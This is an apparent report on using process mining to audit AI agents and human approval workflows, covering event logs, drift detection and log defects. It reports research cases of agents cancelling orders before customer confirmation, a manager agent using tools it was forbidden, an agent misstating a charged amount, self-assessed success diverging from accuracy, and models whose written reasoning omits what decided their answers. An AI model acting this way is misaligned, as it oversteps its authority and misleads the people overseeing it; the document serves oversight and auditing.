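A tool call has a name, but a model call is labelled only "chat", whether the model was planning a search or recommending a payment of €40,000. The analyst therefore needs a rule for mapping model calls to activities.

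*Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) groups calls that share a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. This needs no manual setup and works well when each agent has one job. However, it may split an activity in two when somebody edits the prompt, and it puts all of a general-purpose agent's calls into one group.

Chat agents make the problem harder because they can phrase the same step in many ways, such as "What is your reservation code?" and "Please provide the confirmation number." In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to read all the conversations, write a common list of activity labels and assign one to each reply. They then build an ordinary directly-follows graph and use it to design tests of the points where an agent should stop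 and check.

In these tests, some agents acted before the customer had confirmed. In a simulated airline, an agent cancelled an $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation. In a simulated shop, an agent cancelled a $360.55 order and only then asked whether it should. An event log of the shop conversation contains both a confirmation request and a cancellation, so the fault is visible only in their order. The language model that audited the results classed 81 runs as showing real faults, but a manual check confirmed only 43.

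### Repeated runs of the same task

An agent, unlike a fixed workflow, can take different paths through the same task. Fournier, Limonad and David measured this with a deliberately simple application in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, a 2025 workshop paper from IBM Research. They ran the application 290 times on the expression 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5. They instructed one agent to break expressions into steps, a second to calculate using tools, and a manager agent to delegate and not use the tools itself.

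In most of the runs, the manager used the tools anyway. The calculating agent also sometimes called the tool for evaluating parentheses, although the sum has none, because the model had added some. When the team gave the manager an empty list of tools, it still made some tool calls, and it stopped only after the team also made the instructions stricter. An approval agent could fail the same way. If its instructions tell it to send large invoices to a manager, only the record of its tool calls can show whether it did.

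In their first preprint, Fournier and colleagues described using the agent as the case and the tool as the activity. Taken literally, this would merge one agent's calls from all 290 runs into a single case and separate them from the other agents' calls, hiding where the manager takes over from the calculating agent. The published version uses the run as the case and combines agent and tool into the activity.

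Fournier and colleagues also worked out how many runs such a test needs. To have a 95% chance of seeing a path with probability p at least once, the number of runs n must satisfy

(1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05

For a path that the agent takes 1% of the time, this means at least 299 runs. Only 122 of the 290 runs passed through the decision point that the team examined most closely, which leaves a 29% chance of missing such a path there. A firm that tests its agent on a few dozen invoices will learn very little about rare bypasses.

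Some of the variation comes from unclear instructions. David and colleagues, whose team includes all three calculator-study researchers, tested an agent that controls access to protected resources. Its instructions were to reject users who are "unauthorized and untrusted". The test user, Trudy, was authorised but untrusted, and the expected answer was to reject her. Of 98 valid runs, 58 gave answers grouped as "Allow unless both unauthorized and untrusted", while 37 ended in a refusal. An instruction to refer "large and unusual" invoices to a manager could cause the same inconsistency. Some large but ordinary invoices would then skip the manager, and no difference between the invoices would explain why.

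David and colleagues use such differences to repair the instructions. Their software breaks the recorded outputs into features, uses a decision tree to find those that separate good runs from bad ones, and has a language model write additional instructions. In a comparison of four models on the access task, accuracy rose from 50% to between 86% and 99%. On four public benchmarks, the method beat the unmodified agents by an average of 12 percentage points. Nobody has tested whether repeating the analysis on a fresh sample of runs yields the same instructions. The method uses the text of inputs and outputs, so default telemetry would not be enough.

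One of their side results bears on hollowed-out approvals. In one benchmark, an agent drafted an answer and a second step was supposed to check it. The second step returned the draft unchanged in 68% of failed runs and 55% of successful ones. It is therefore hard to tell from an unchanged draft whether the step checked the answer properly, just as it is when a human reviewer changes nothing.

In *COMPASS*, Dorsch, Henselmann and Harth looked for paths that lead to poor results in an agent that answers questions about semiconductor suppliers by querying a database. The agent could search for a company, describe an entry or run a query, and the team treated these tools as activities. They asked it 69 questions ten times each, for 690 cases. In unsuccessful runs, the agent went straight from searching to querying 14% of the time, compared with 9% in successful ones. After the team added rules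 about step order to the agent's instructions, the overall share of these premature queries fell from 10% to 5%.

Accuracy improved on questions that needed up to three links between database entries, but fell on the hardest ones, from 0.20 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dorsch and colleagues suspect that the fixed steps made the agent too rigid. If a firm makes its approval agent follow a fixed sequence, the log may be tidier but the agent may be somewhat less accurate on unusual invoices.

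### A claim that went back and forth

Process mining vendors now sell this kind of analysis. *AIエージェントの業務プロセスも監視すべき Celonisが「エージェントマイニング」を提案* (大河原, 2026), a Japanese trade press article, reports on a 1 April 2026 briefing where Celonis presented "agent mining" as an addition to its products. The main example is a European insurer with two AI agents. An intake agent checked each claim for the required documents and passed it to an assessment agent. For estimated payouts above €5,000, the assessment agent needed an additional itemised document and returned the claim if it was missing. The intake agent's list did not include this document, so it sent the claim straight back.

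Both agents followed their rules, so a conformance check of either one alone would have found nothing wrong. The loop shows up only in a log that groups both agents' steps by claim. According to Celonis, the insurer added the missing requirement to the intake agent's rules and now sends a claim to a person after more than three round trips between the agents.

This is a vendor's account of an unnamed customer, with no figures for how many claims looped or for how long. The mechanism is plausible, and counting the handovers within each claim would reveal it. Celonis's other example deserves more caution. At a call centre, the software identified conversations that the AI had passed to a person but could have resolved alone, and the company then reduced such transfers. This saves work when a transfer is unnecessary, but if the transfer was a required approval, the same change would automate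 that approval.

### Recording what the reviewer did

An agent trace usually stops when the agent asks for approval, so the analyst needs another record to see what the reviewer did next. If the approval system stores only the final text and the reviewer's name, the analyst cannot tell whether the reviewer accepted the agent's draft, corrected a detail or reversed the recommendation.

Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a common format for recording how reviewers respond to an agent's work. CHAP is a draft from the company Brightbeam AI, which describes it as ready for experiments and early pilots. It has separate events for approving, rejecting, overriding, abstaining and escalating. An override event includes a reference to the original draft, the exact changes, the result, the reviewer and the reviewer's reason. An optional flag records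 whether the reviewer refined the agent's decision or replaced it.

If the agent's draft recommends approving an invoice, the events affect the override rate as follows:

| What the reviewer did | CHAP event | Departs from the recommendation? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the draft unchanged | Approve | No |
| Corrected the cost centre but still approved payment | Override, same intent | No |
| Changed the draft to refuse payment | Override, different intent | Yes |
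| Turned the draft down | Reject | Usually, but the reviewer may only want a better draft |
| Declined to decide, or passed it on | Abstain or escalate | No decision yet |

Without the flag, a reviewer who corrects many cost centres would seem highly independent. But Shahid and colleagues do not define exactly where refinement ends and replacement begins, so a firm has to write its own rule before comparing reviewers.

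CHAP can also record why nobody reviewed a case. In one sample policy, important tasks always get a full review, while the depth of review for other tasks depends on the agent's stated confidence. Below 0.70, a person reviews everything. At 0.85 or above, the system may skip the review or check only a sample. The log stores this choice with the policy behind it, which would let an analyst distinguish a permitted skip from a bypassed approval. But the confidence figure comes from the model, and CHAP does not guarantee its accuracy, so an overconfident agent could reduce its own supervision. The analyst should also check for time-limited questions to staff, because CHAP lets a default answer apply when nobody responds, and that default is not a human decision.

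The sample records include a ticket number, so they can be joined to records in the firm's other systems if those systems store it too. Shahid and colleagues leave it to firms and regulators to judge whether such records satisfy legal logging duties. They also say that the protocol cannot defend against a person who approves without reading. It can still make such an approval easier to investigate, for instance by preserving the exact draft that the reviewer saw.

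### Gaps in the agent's own records

Many firms keep only a sample of their telemetry to save storage. If the example firm keeps a random 10% of its agent traces, it needs about 3,000 runs instead of 299 to give an analyst a 95% chance of seeing a path that 1% of runs take. Selective sampling is worse, because some systems keep slow or failed runs and discard most of the others, and an agent that pays an invoice without asking anyone is likely to be fast and free of errors. Analysts need a random sample to estimate how common bypasses are, and every run to check that no invoice bypassed approval.

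Agents' tools also change more often than the steps of an ERP system. If a developer adds a second payment tool, a rule that checks only the first will miss every payment made with the new one. Renaming a tool makes it look like a new activity. The firm should keep a dated list of the tools available to each agent, including those it never used, to distinguish an agent that could have asked a manager but didn't from one that had no way to ask.

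A deeper problem is that the system under examination often writes the evidence. In the COMPASS study, the labels "successful" and "unsuccessful" were the agent's own assessment of its work. After the first change to its instructions, the share of runs it labelled successful fell from 69% to 65%, even though its measured accuracy rose on all but the hardest questions. One of the shop agents that Lin and colleagues tested told a customer that she had paid $7.01 when it had charged her gift card $8.01, so an analyst who relied on that message would have recorded the wrong payment.

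For payments and approvals, the record of the system that carried them out is better evidence than the agent's own trace, provided the agent cannot edit that record. Hash-linked logs such as CHAP's make later changes detectable, but they do not reveal whether an entry was false when it was recorded.

### Stated reasons as evidence

Agent traces may contain a written reason for each step, which ERP logs almost never do. For example, an agent might note that it recommends approval because an invoice matches its purchase order. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani et al., 2026), a manifesto by 18 researchers from universities and companies, says that agents should be able to explain their behaviour and treats this as a condition of deploying them. It also calls for "framed autonomy", in which agents choose their own actions only within a frame of process rules and organisational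 goals. This frame can include segregation of duties.

An agent's explanation is useful for deciding where to look, but it may not describe what caused the action. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to exam-style questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old and the task was artificial, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current invoice agent would behave. But the results show that a model can give a fluent explanation that omits what decided its answer.

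The invented firm can test the reasons its agent gives. It copies an invoice that the agent recommended for approval, citing a matching purchase order, and changes the order in the copy so that it no longer matches. It then runs both versions in a test system without access to payments, repeating each run because the agent's output may vary on identical input. If the agent recommends approval in 19 of 20 runs with the matching order and in 18 of 20 without it, the match had little or no effect on the recommendation, and the agent's explanation would have misled an approver who relied on it.

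## Dating the change in a workflow

In its first quarter with the tool, the invented firm paid 100 invoices without a recorded decision and 200 that the tool had approved. These totals do not show when people began deciding fewer invoices, or whether the tool was the reason. Concept drift is a change over time in how a process runs. According to *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021), it can affect the order of steps, the data, the timing or other aspects of the process.

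### Four forms of drift

Bose, van der Aalst and colleagues, in *Dealing With Concept Drifts in Process Mining* (2014), distinguish four forms:

| Form | How the process changes | Example at the invented firm |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | A new version replaces the old one at once | The tool starts deciding all invoices under €20,000 on the same day |
| Gradual | Both versions run side by side until the old one disappears | One desk after another lets the tool decide |
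| Incremental | Several small changes lead to the new version | The firm raises the tool's limit to €12,000, then €15,000, then €20,000 |
| Recurring | Versions alternate | The tool decides only during the year-end rush |

A staged AI rollout usually produces gradual drift. *Detecting Sudden and Gradual Drifts in Business Processes from Execution Traces* (Maaradji, Dumas and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an insurer that introduces a new check. The insurer can apply the check to every claim at once, or start with short-term, low-value claims and extend it over time. A rollout by desk is sudden at each desk but gradual for the whole firm, so the dates are easier to find if the analyst splits the log by desk. If the firm also widens the tool's authority at each stage, the drift is partly incremental, though *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that some researchers treat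 incremental drift as a variant of gradual drift.

### Comparing two windows

To detect drift, the analyst describes each stretch of the log, called a window, by features such as how many cases took each path. A statistical test then compares neighbouring windows, and the process probably changed where they differ most.

Suppose that people decided 147 of 150 invoices in the third week of the quarter and 128 of 150 in the sixth. If the underlying share had not changed, the best estimate for each week would be 137.5 invoices decided by people and 12.5 others. The chi-square statistic takes the gap between each observed count and its estimate, squares it, divides it by the estimate and adds up the results:

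χ² = 2 × 9.5²/137.5 + 2 × 9.5²/12.5 ≈ 15.8

With one degree of freedom, chance alone produces a value above 10.8 in 0.1% of comparisons. The drop is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but it could have happened at any time between the two weeks. To date the drop more precisely, the analyst slides two adjacent windows through the log, one invoice at a time, and notes the boundary position at which the windows differ most.

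Bose and colleagues sort cases by their first event, but an invoice that arrived before a change may reach the approver after the change. Sorting by arrival can then date a change in approvals too early. It is better to sort by the time of the decision, or of the payment if there was no decision.

### Window size and repeated tests

Assume that 2% of invoices originally had no decision by a person, as in the third week, and that the share suddenly rises to the sixth week's 14.7%. The size of the window determines how soon a test at the 0.1% threshold detects this:

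| Invoices per window | Cases without a human decision needed for an alarm | Cases expected in a full window after the change | Invoices after the change before an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 | 7 | Usually no alarm |
| 150 | 18 | 22 | About 120 |
| 600 | 34 | 88 | About 175 |

At 30 invoices per working day, a window of 150 triggers an alarm after about four days and a window of 600 after about six. Large windows can also hide short changes. If the tool decided invoices for only one week, the window of 600 would contain about 31 cases without a human decision, too few to trigger one.

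Windows of 50 could detect the change with a looser threshold. At the 5% threshold, seven cases are enough, but one test in 20 gives a false alarm when nothing has changed. A log of n cases allows n − 2w + 1 comparisons between adjacent windows of w cases, so 2,000 invoices and windows of 150 allow 1,701 tests. If nothing changed, about 85 of these would still exceed the 5% threshold and about two would exceed the 0.1% threshold. Neighbouring tests share nearly all their invoices, so false alarms come in clusters, and twenty alarms in a row are much weaker evidence than twenty independent ones.

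Comparing each week only with the one before takes 12 tests a quarter, which at the 5% threshold still gives a nearly one-in-two chance of at least one false alarm.

### Three detectors and their accuracy

Bose and colleagues use features that describe which activities follow which to detect changes in a process. They simulated 6,000 insurance claims in a process that changed four times. With features that recorded only whether an activity always, sometimes or never follows another, they missed one of the changes. They found all four with a measure that also reflects how often activities occur.

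They also examined 116 applications for advertising permits at a Dutch municipality and found four possible changes. The clearest came with a case that began on 4 October 2004. Until then, staff had checked only two of 43 applications for completeness, and afterwards the check was mandatory. Losing an approval step would be the same kind of change in reverse. Each window held only ten cases, so some of the three weaker signals may be noise.

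Maaradji and colleagues compare whole paths. Their software merges paths that differ only in the order of parallel steps, so two checks swapping places does not count as a change. It then uses a chi-square test to compare path counts in an older and a newer window, adjusting the window size as it goes. To detect gradual drift, it also tests the cases between two sudden changes to determine whether the changes are separate or mark the start and end of one transition.

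A newer detector, described in *Machine learning-based detection of concept drift in business processes* (Kraus and van der Aa, 2025), uses an image-recognition model trained on 40,000 artificial logs with known changes. The detector divides a log into 200 windows, calculates how similar each window is to every other, and turns the results into an image in which drift appears as a pattern.

They compared it with earlier detectors on 7,500 more artificial logs. Precision is the share of reported changes that are real, recall is the share of real changes that the detector finds, and F1 combines the two. A reported change counts as correct if its distance from the true change is at most 5% of the log's length, which would be 100 invoices at the invented firm.

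| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 without noise | F1 with noise in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Maaradji and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.67 | below 0.01 |
| Kraus and van der Aa | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The learned detector had an advantage because the same program generated its training and test logs. But it also did best on 115 artificial logs from other sources, with an F1 of 0.92. These logs average 1,700 cases, close to the number the invented firm handles in a quarter. The F1 fell to 0.56 when the reported change had to be within 1% of the log's length, or about 17 cases, so the detector can find the right week more reliably than the right day.

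Kraus and van der Aa's detector is weaker on gradual changes, the kind of drift that a staged rollout produces, with a recall of only 0.62. It may also miss drift entirely. Kraus and van der Aa write that it wrongly finds drift in one of ten drift-free logs, but they report a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.91 for such logs, which indicates the opposite error. By the usual definitions, these figures mean that the detector recognised every drift-free log, but that about 9% of the logs it declared drift-free did contain a change.

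Real logs rarely come with a list of true changes. In a hospital log, the learned detector found one sudden change, around 12 June 2006, while an earlier method had found two, in November 2005 and around 7 July 2006. *An Experimental Evaluation of Process Concept Drift Detection* (Adams, Pitsch and colleagues, 2023) tested several older detectors and found that none worked well on every criterion. An analyst should try more than one detector and treat the date of a change as a range.

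### Changes that leave the path intact

All three detectors, as tested, use only the activities and their order. Suppose that, of the 22 invoices no person decided in the sixth week, the tool approved 15 and seven had no decision event. The 15 automatic approvals follow the normal path, so an order-based detector compares three missing decisions in the third week with seven in the sixth. The chi-square is then 1.7, below even the 5% threshold of 3.8. The detector in *A Robust and Accurate Approach to Detect Process Drifts from Event Streams* (2021) would not run a test, because it tests only when a new pair of consecutive activities appears, and some invoices had already gone straight from scoring to payment.

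A simple remedy is to include the resource in the activity name. If the log distinguishes "decide (person)" from "decide (software)", an order-based detector can register the automatic approvals. The analyst can also label decisions by whether the person opened the invoice first, so that the same detector can register one sign that people are approving invoices without really reviewing them.

Hollowing out can also appear as a change in the decision rule. In *An End-to-End Approach for Online Decision Mining and Decision Drift Analysis*, Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma (2023) define decision drift as a change in a decision point, its possible outcomes or the rule for choosing between them. Their software mines a rule from recent cases and monitors its accuracy, the share of cases taking each path, and the average data values. If any of these changes significantly, it mines the rule again.

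Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma tested this on simulated loan applications, and only for sudden changes. In one test, the amount above which a loan needed an extensive check dropped from 80,000 to 50,000, and the software detected the change after 505 cases, which would be more than three weeks of invoices at the invented firm. It detected an additional type of check after 62 cases, but the first new rule it mined was wrong. On a real loan log, it mined the rules again 19 times, although the researchers think the log probably contained no decision drift.

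The hypothetical firm could mine a rule from decisions made before it adopted the tool, then monitor the rule's accuracy afterwards. Suppose approvers used to reject invoices from new suppliers without a contract but now approve them whenever the tool recommends it. The old rule would become less accurate, even though the path stayed the same. But if the tool's recommendations mostly match the old rule, approvers could stop reading invoices without causing measurable decision drift.

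The override rate can drift too. Suppose 16 of the quarter's 25 overrides fell in the first month and three in the last, with the same number of decisions in both. The chi-square for those two months is 9.0, above the 1% threshold of 6.6. Approvers may have grown complacent, or the tool may have improved.

Decision times need a different comparison. *Time-aware Concept Drift Detection Using the Earth Mover's Distance* (Brockhoff, Uysal and van der Aalst) extends drift detection to time. The earth mover's distance measures how far, on average, one distribution has to shift to match another. If half of all decisions drop from 240 seconds to 20 and the rest stay the same, the distance is 110 seconds.

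Slow changes are easy to miss with any of these measures. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) warns that window-based methods may respond slowly when successive observations are similar. If the number of invoices decided by people fell from 147 to 128 a week in steps of one or two, no two neighbouring weeks would differ significantly. The analyst should therefore also compare each week with a fixed period before the launch.

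### Linking the change to the AI tool

A change near the launch date may have another cause. Bose and colleagues note that government bodies and insurers check a smaller share of cases when too much work is waiting. If the firm launched its tool in the busiest month, approvals might have become rarer anyway. Comparing those weeks with the same weeks of the previous year would help separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the workload.

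Changing a threshold can have a similar effect. In another of their examples, an insurer raises the limit for "high" claims, so a €1,000 claim that counted as high last year now takes the route for low ones. The analyst can control for this by comparing only cases that the old and new limits treat alike. Reorganisations and informal changes are harder to deal with. Maaradji and colleagues mention staff turnover and workarounds that gradually become normal practice, and these may not leave a dated document.

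A staggered rollout provides a comparison group. Suppose the firm lets the tool decide invoices at desk A from the fourth week and at desk B from the eighth, and each desk handles 75 invoices a week:

| Invoices decided by people | Third week | Sixth week | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk A | 74 | 57 | −17 |
| Desk B | 73 | 71 | −2 |

If the desks would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the tool accounts for 15 of the 17 at desk A. A similar drop at desk B after the eighth week would strengthen the evidence that the tool caused the change. A simultaneous drop at both desks in the fourth week would suggest a shared cause. The comparison fails if the firm chose desk A because its invoices were simpler, or if desk A started sending difficult invoices to desk B. A parallel run like the one at If avoids this problem because people and the model work on the same cases.

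Deployment records can supply the date independently. Some adaptive workflow systems keep change logs, which *CONDA-PM* (2020) describes as records of changes to the whole process and to individual cases. Bose and colleagues found that very few systems provided such logs. For an AI tool, the record should cover model versions, score thresholds, instructions and, above all, the tool's permission to decide. If two of these changed in the same week, analysts cannot separate their effects by date alone.

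The firm also needs figures from before the launch. In *AI-Decision Checkpoints for AI-Augmented Business Process Management*, Jalali (2026) proposes measuring a baseline before any redesign and documenting the reasons for each decision to adopt AI. Jalali developed the approach for a university course with a fictitious bank, and the suggested indicators mostly measure speed and workload. To study approvals, the firm would have to add the share of cases people decide, how long they take to decide and the errors they catch.

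### When agents change the activities themselves

Drift detectors usually assume that the set of activities stays roughly the same. In *Mining the Self-Rewriting System*, Darbari, Salavati and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents undermine this assumption, because a system that includes agents may add, modify or retire tools, roles and skills while it runs. They call change caused by a system's own earlier decisions "endogenous drift". For example, an invoice agent that learns from its past approvals may change its behaviour without anyone at the firm deploying anything. The deployment record would then include the change only if the system logged its own updates.

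Darbari and colleagues, most of whom work at Nokia, also argue that monitoring each part separately cannot always identify the cause. For example, one alarm might track changes in an agent's tools and another changes in its instructions. One fault could set off both alarms on half of all days and neither on the rest, while a different fault could set off exactly one alarm each day, with each alarm going off half the time. Each alarm goes off equally often under either fault, so only their joint pattern distinguishes the two. This example shows that separate monitoring can fail, but not how often it does. Darbari and colleagues propose a benchmark to test the claim but have not yet reported results from it.

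Until such methods exist, an analyst can group tools by their effect, such as "request approval", "decide" or "pay", and run the detector on both the groups and the original names. Replacing one payment tool with another then appears as a change in names but not in the process. Someone has to classify each new tool before its events can be compared.

Combined skills need more care. If an agent turns "check invoice, request approval, pay" into one reusable skill, the log may show one event instead of three. The approval request may still happen inside the skill or may have been dropped, and the analyst can tell only from the skill's definition or the spans inside it.

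## Log defects and the coverage that each finding requires

Every method so far depends on an accurate log of what happened and when. Logs are often wrong, and many ordinary recording errors look just like a lost approval.

*Wanna improve process mining results?* (Bose, Mans and van der Aalst, 2013) sorts these errors into 27 types, according to the part of the log at fault and whether the data are missing, incorrect, imprecise or irrelevant. *Event log imperfection patterns for process mining* (Suriadi, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) describes 11 patterns that recur in real logs. *Root-cause Analysis of Process-data Quality Problems* (Andrews, Emamjome and colleagues, 2022) traces those patterns to causes such as the design of a form. It also cites a review of 152 process mining case studies, of which only a small minority dealt with data quality in an informed way.

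### Bypasses that did not happen

If a manager approves something by e-mail and nobody records it, the approval step looks bypassed. Recorded approvals can also seem to be missing.

In a "scattered event", the facts about a step are hidden in the attributes of other events, often in a free-text field. At the invented firm, a payment row might record an approval in the comment "OK per Weber, 4 March". The analyst can build a decision event from this comment but should mark the event as derived, since anyone could have typed the comment after the payment.

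**A missing decision may be recorded under another case.** Hospitals often give a patient one number in the emergency department and another on admission, and Andrews and colleagues warn that simply combining the two databases splits one patient's stay into two cases. If the firm's approval software records INV-1041 as DOC-5530, the combined log will have the payment in one case and the decision alone in another. The analyst can look for this error by counting decisions that have no invoice.

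Object-centric logs have a similar weakness. *Object-centric event-data imperfection patterns* (Sadeghianasl, Wynn and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that links laboratory tests ordered in intensive care to the patient's earlier emergency visit, so the intensive-care stay seems to begin with a long, unexplained wait. Similarly, an approval would disappear from an invoice's history if the log linked the approval only to the purchase order.

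**The decision step may have another name.** One system may call it "approve" and another "release", or a clerk may type "aprove". Some systems put the case number into the label, so each invoice has a different activity name. A rule that matches only "decide" misses all of these. A label can also have two meanings. If "approve" covers both accepting a new supplier and accepting an invoice, an invoice with only the supplier approval passes the test, and the analyst misses a real bypass.

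**A record missing from the log may have been removed during extraction.** In a hypothetical example from Andrews and colleagues, hospital staff record every patient, but privacy rules bar the database administrator from releasing certain groups. If a firm withheld confidential approvals but released all payments, its most sensitive invoices would appear to have skipped approval.

### Decisions that look instantaneous

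Suppose Weber's approval screen has three boxes, for documents read, supplier verified, and decision. He spends 12 minutes on the form and clicks "save" at 14:47. The software writes three events, all timestamped 14:47, so the log shows a review that took no time. An analyst looking for approvals given with little or no review would put Weber near the top of the list.

This defect usually appears as the same group of activities sharing a timestamp in case after case. If every approver's checks and decision have the same timestamp to the second, the form is probably the cause. Merging the three events into one removes the false impression of speed, but the duration of the review remains unknown.

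Some systems also write every field to the log when a user has changed only one. Suppose a clerk opens Weber's form the day after the payment to correct a cost centre. The log then contains a second decision event, dated after the payment and under the clerk's name, which looks like a late approval by someone with no authority to give it. Comparing the old and new values would show that the decision had not changed.

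Low-level events can make a cursory approval look thorough. If the approval screen automatically loads a preview of each attachment, the access record may show that the approver opened every document. Before relying on such records, the analyst should approve a test invoice without reading anything and check which events appear in the log.

Even accurate times can mislead when people have a target to meet. Andrews and colleagues describe Australian hospitals that had financial incentives to move an agreed percentage of patients out of the emergency department within four hours. Many opened short-stay units that were attached to the department but separate in the software. The software recorded patients who moved there as having left the department, and the number of stays just under four hours rose markedly. If the invented firm gave its approvers a time limit, an "on hold" status that stopped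 the clock could similarly distort review times.

### Payments that seem to come first

Checking the rule "pay only after decide" often requires comparing times from two systems. If the approval system's clock runs eight minutes fast, an approval given at 07:55 is logged at 08:03, and the 08:00 payment run appears to break the rule. A clock that runs eight minutes slow is worse, because an approval given at 08:05 is logged at 07:57 and the check misses a real violation.

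The size of the error helps identify its cause. A fast clock produces false reversals no longer than the clock error, while systems in different time zones usually disagree by whole hours. A program that expects American dates stores an approval dated 05/03, meaning 5 March, as 3 May, so the approval seems to come two months late. It can't misread 14/03 this way because there is no fourteenth month, so these false reversals affect only decisions from the first twelve days of a month.

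People also enter wrong dates. Suppose the tool scores an invoice at 23:50 on 9 March and a manager approves it at 00:10, entering the correct time but leaving the date at 9 March. The approval then seems to come 23 hours and 40 minutes before the score. An analyst might conclude that the manager decided without the tool's recommendation, although the recommendation was on the screen at the time.

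*Enhancing Event Log Quality*, by Fischer, Goel and colleagues, covers how to detect and measure timestamp faults. Measuring them first is sensible, because a log with a known clock error of eight minutes is still good evidence that a payment was made three days before its approval.

### How many of the 100 bypasses are real

Suppose people at the invented firm gave 4% of their decisions by e-mail and nobody logged those. The 1,700 logged decisions are then 96% of a total of about 1,771, so about 71 are missing from the log. If all 71 were approvals, only 29 of the 100 apparent bypasses are real.

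A log that contains 96% of all decisions sounds nearly complete, yet most of its alarms would be wrong. This is a base-rate problem: approvals are so much more common than bypasses that losing a small share of them produces more false cases than there are real ones. If *n* is the number of logged human decisions and *u* the share that nobody logged, then

missing decisions = n × u / (1 − u)

At 2%, about 35 decisions would be missing. At 5.6%, there would be 100, enough to explain every apparent bypass.

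The log provides a partial check on these figures. In the logged decisions, people rejected 11.5% of invoices. If managers rejected invoices by e-mail at a similar rate, about eight of the 71 e-mailed decisions would be rejections, and the log would contain invoices that stop after the score. It contains no such invoices, so either managers used e-mail only to approve invoices, perhaps urgent ones, or fewer than 4% of the decisions went unlogged.

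To replace the assumed 4% with evidence, someone has to check the invoices by hand, or a random sample of them if there are too many. Suppose a checker draws 30 of the 100 and finds an approval dated before the payment for 21, but none for the other nine. The best estimate is 30 real bypasses among the 100, with a plausible range of roughly 17 to 46. The firm should decide before the check what counts as proof. An e-mail with a server's timestamp is much better evidence than a manager's memory of a telephone call.

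The checker should also sample invoices that passed the test. People approved 1,505 invoices that the firm then paid. If a sample of 100 of these includes two where someone entered the decision after the payment and backdated it, the corrected estimate is

100 × 9/30 + 1,505 × 2/100 ≈ 30 + 30 = 60

The two backdated approvals double the estimate, because each invoice in that sample represents 15 others. They also make the estimate very uncertain, since finding two in a sample of 100 is consistent with about four to 106 backdated approvals in the whole group. Further checking should therefore start with the invoices that looked normal.

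### Repairs that insert an approval

Analysts usually clean a log before they use it, and cleaning can remove the evidence. The *Data Quality Checklist* from Fluxicon, the company behind Disco, advises analysts to compare the number of cases left after cleaning with the original number. This check is useful, but even a small loss can matter. In the invented firm's log, treating invoices without a decision as incomplete and deleting them would leave 95% of the cases but remove every apparent bypass, as a variant filter would.

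Model-based repair is more dangerous because no cases disappear. The software aligns each trace with a process model and replaces it with the model's version. If the model is the written procedure, all 100 traces R, S, P become R, S, D, P, whether a manager approved the invoice by e-mail or nobody approved it. The repaired log has a perfect fitness score. If the software also estimates a time and a resource for each inserted step, the log may list Weber as the approver of an invoice he never saw.

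Inferring a missing step from the recorded steps around it is reasonable where the missing step must have happened. If scanners record a suitcase at both ends of a conveyor belt, the suitcase travelled along the belt even if a scanner in the middle failed. But a firm can pay an invoice that nobody approved, so a record of the payment doesn't prove that someone approved it.

Merging labels carries a similar risk. If the analyst treats "checked" as another word for "approved", the log will show approvals that nobody gave. The website *Event Log Imperfection Patterns*, which accompanies the work of Suriadi and colleagues, therefore lists each remedy with its possible side effects. *Detection and interactive repair of event ordering imperfection in process logs* (Dixit, Suriadi and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method for correcting events in the wrong order that at least involves the analyst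 in the changes.

The analyst should keep the original log, mark every event that the software inserted or moved, and exclude inserted decisions from any count of approvals. Running each test on both the original and the repaired log is also worthwhile. If the number of bypasses falls from 100 to zero after the repair, the repair has determined the result.

### What the log must contain

Each finding about approvals needs different data:

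| Finding | What the log must record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassed approval | Every decision event, an identifier that matches it to the payment, and the rule in force at the time | Unlogged approvals look like bypasses |
| Automatic approval | The true identity of the person or software that decided | Software that uses an employee's login counts as a person |
| Hollowed-out approval | The score shown, the time of display, access to documents and the final decision | Careful and careless approvals look the same |
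| Effects across cases | Identifiers for each AI output and model version | One faulty output looks like many unrelated errors |
| Date of the change | The same kind of record from before the tool's adoption | A change in logging looks like a change in the work |

The invented firm's original log is enough to find automatic approvals made under the tool's own login. Studying hollowed-out approvals would also require records of when Weber first saw the score and whether he opened the invoice, which the log lacks.

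Small gaps in several fields can together leave many decisions with incomplete records. If the log records each of the four items needed to detect hollowed-out approvals in 95% of cases, and the gaps are independent, only 81% of decisions have all four. In practice, gaps tend to cluster. If approvals from a mobile phone leave no record of opened documents, a manager who travels a lot will seem to approve without reading them.

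Completeness is easier to test for payments than for decisions. The firm can compare the 1,805 payments in its log with its bank statements, which are an independent record. No outside party keeps a list of the decisions its managers made, so the firm has to use hand-checked samples to estimate what the log is missing.

Dating a change is especially hard if the firm introduced new approval software at the same time as the AI tool. Suppose the old software logged approvals but not rejections. Rejections would seem to begin on launch day, and a drift detector would find a sudden change that happened only in the records.

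### Thin evidence in a large log

Even a complete log may contain too few comparable cases. Pal and Bhattacharya measured this in the BPI Challenge 2019 purchasing log, which has 251,734 cases.

They began by describing the state of a case only by its latest activity, which gave 42 states. Adding the type of item and a rule about matching invoices to received goods gave 190. Adding the value and whether a person or a system had acted gave 668. They then counted how often each next step had followed each state, and called a combination thinly supported if the log had fewer examples than some threshold:

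| Description of the state | States | Steps with under 200 examples | Steps with under 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity only | 42 | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Plus item type and goods-receipt rule | 190 | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Plus value and type of actor | 668 | 4.6% | 12.5% |

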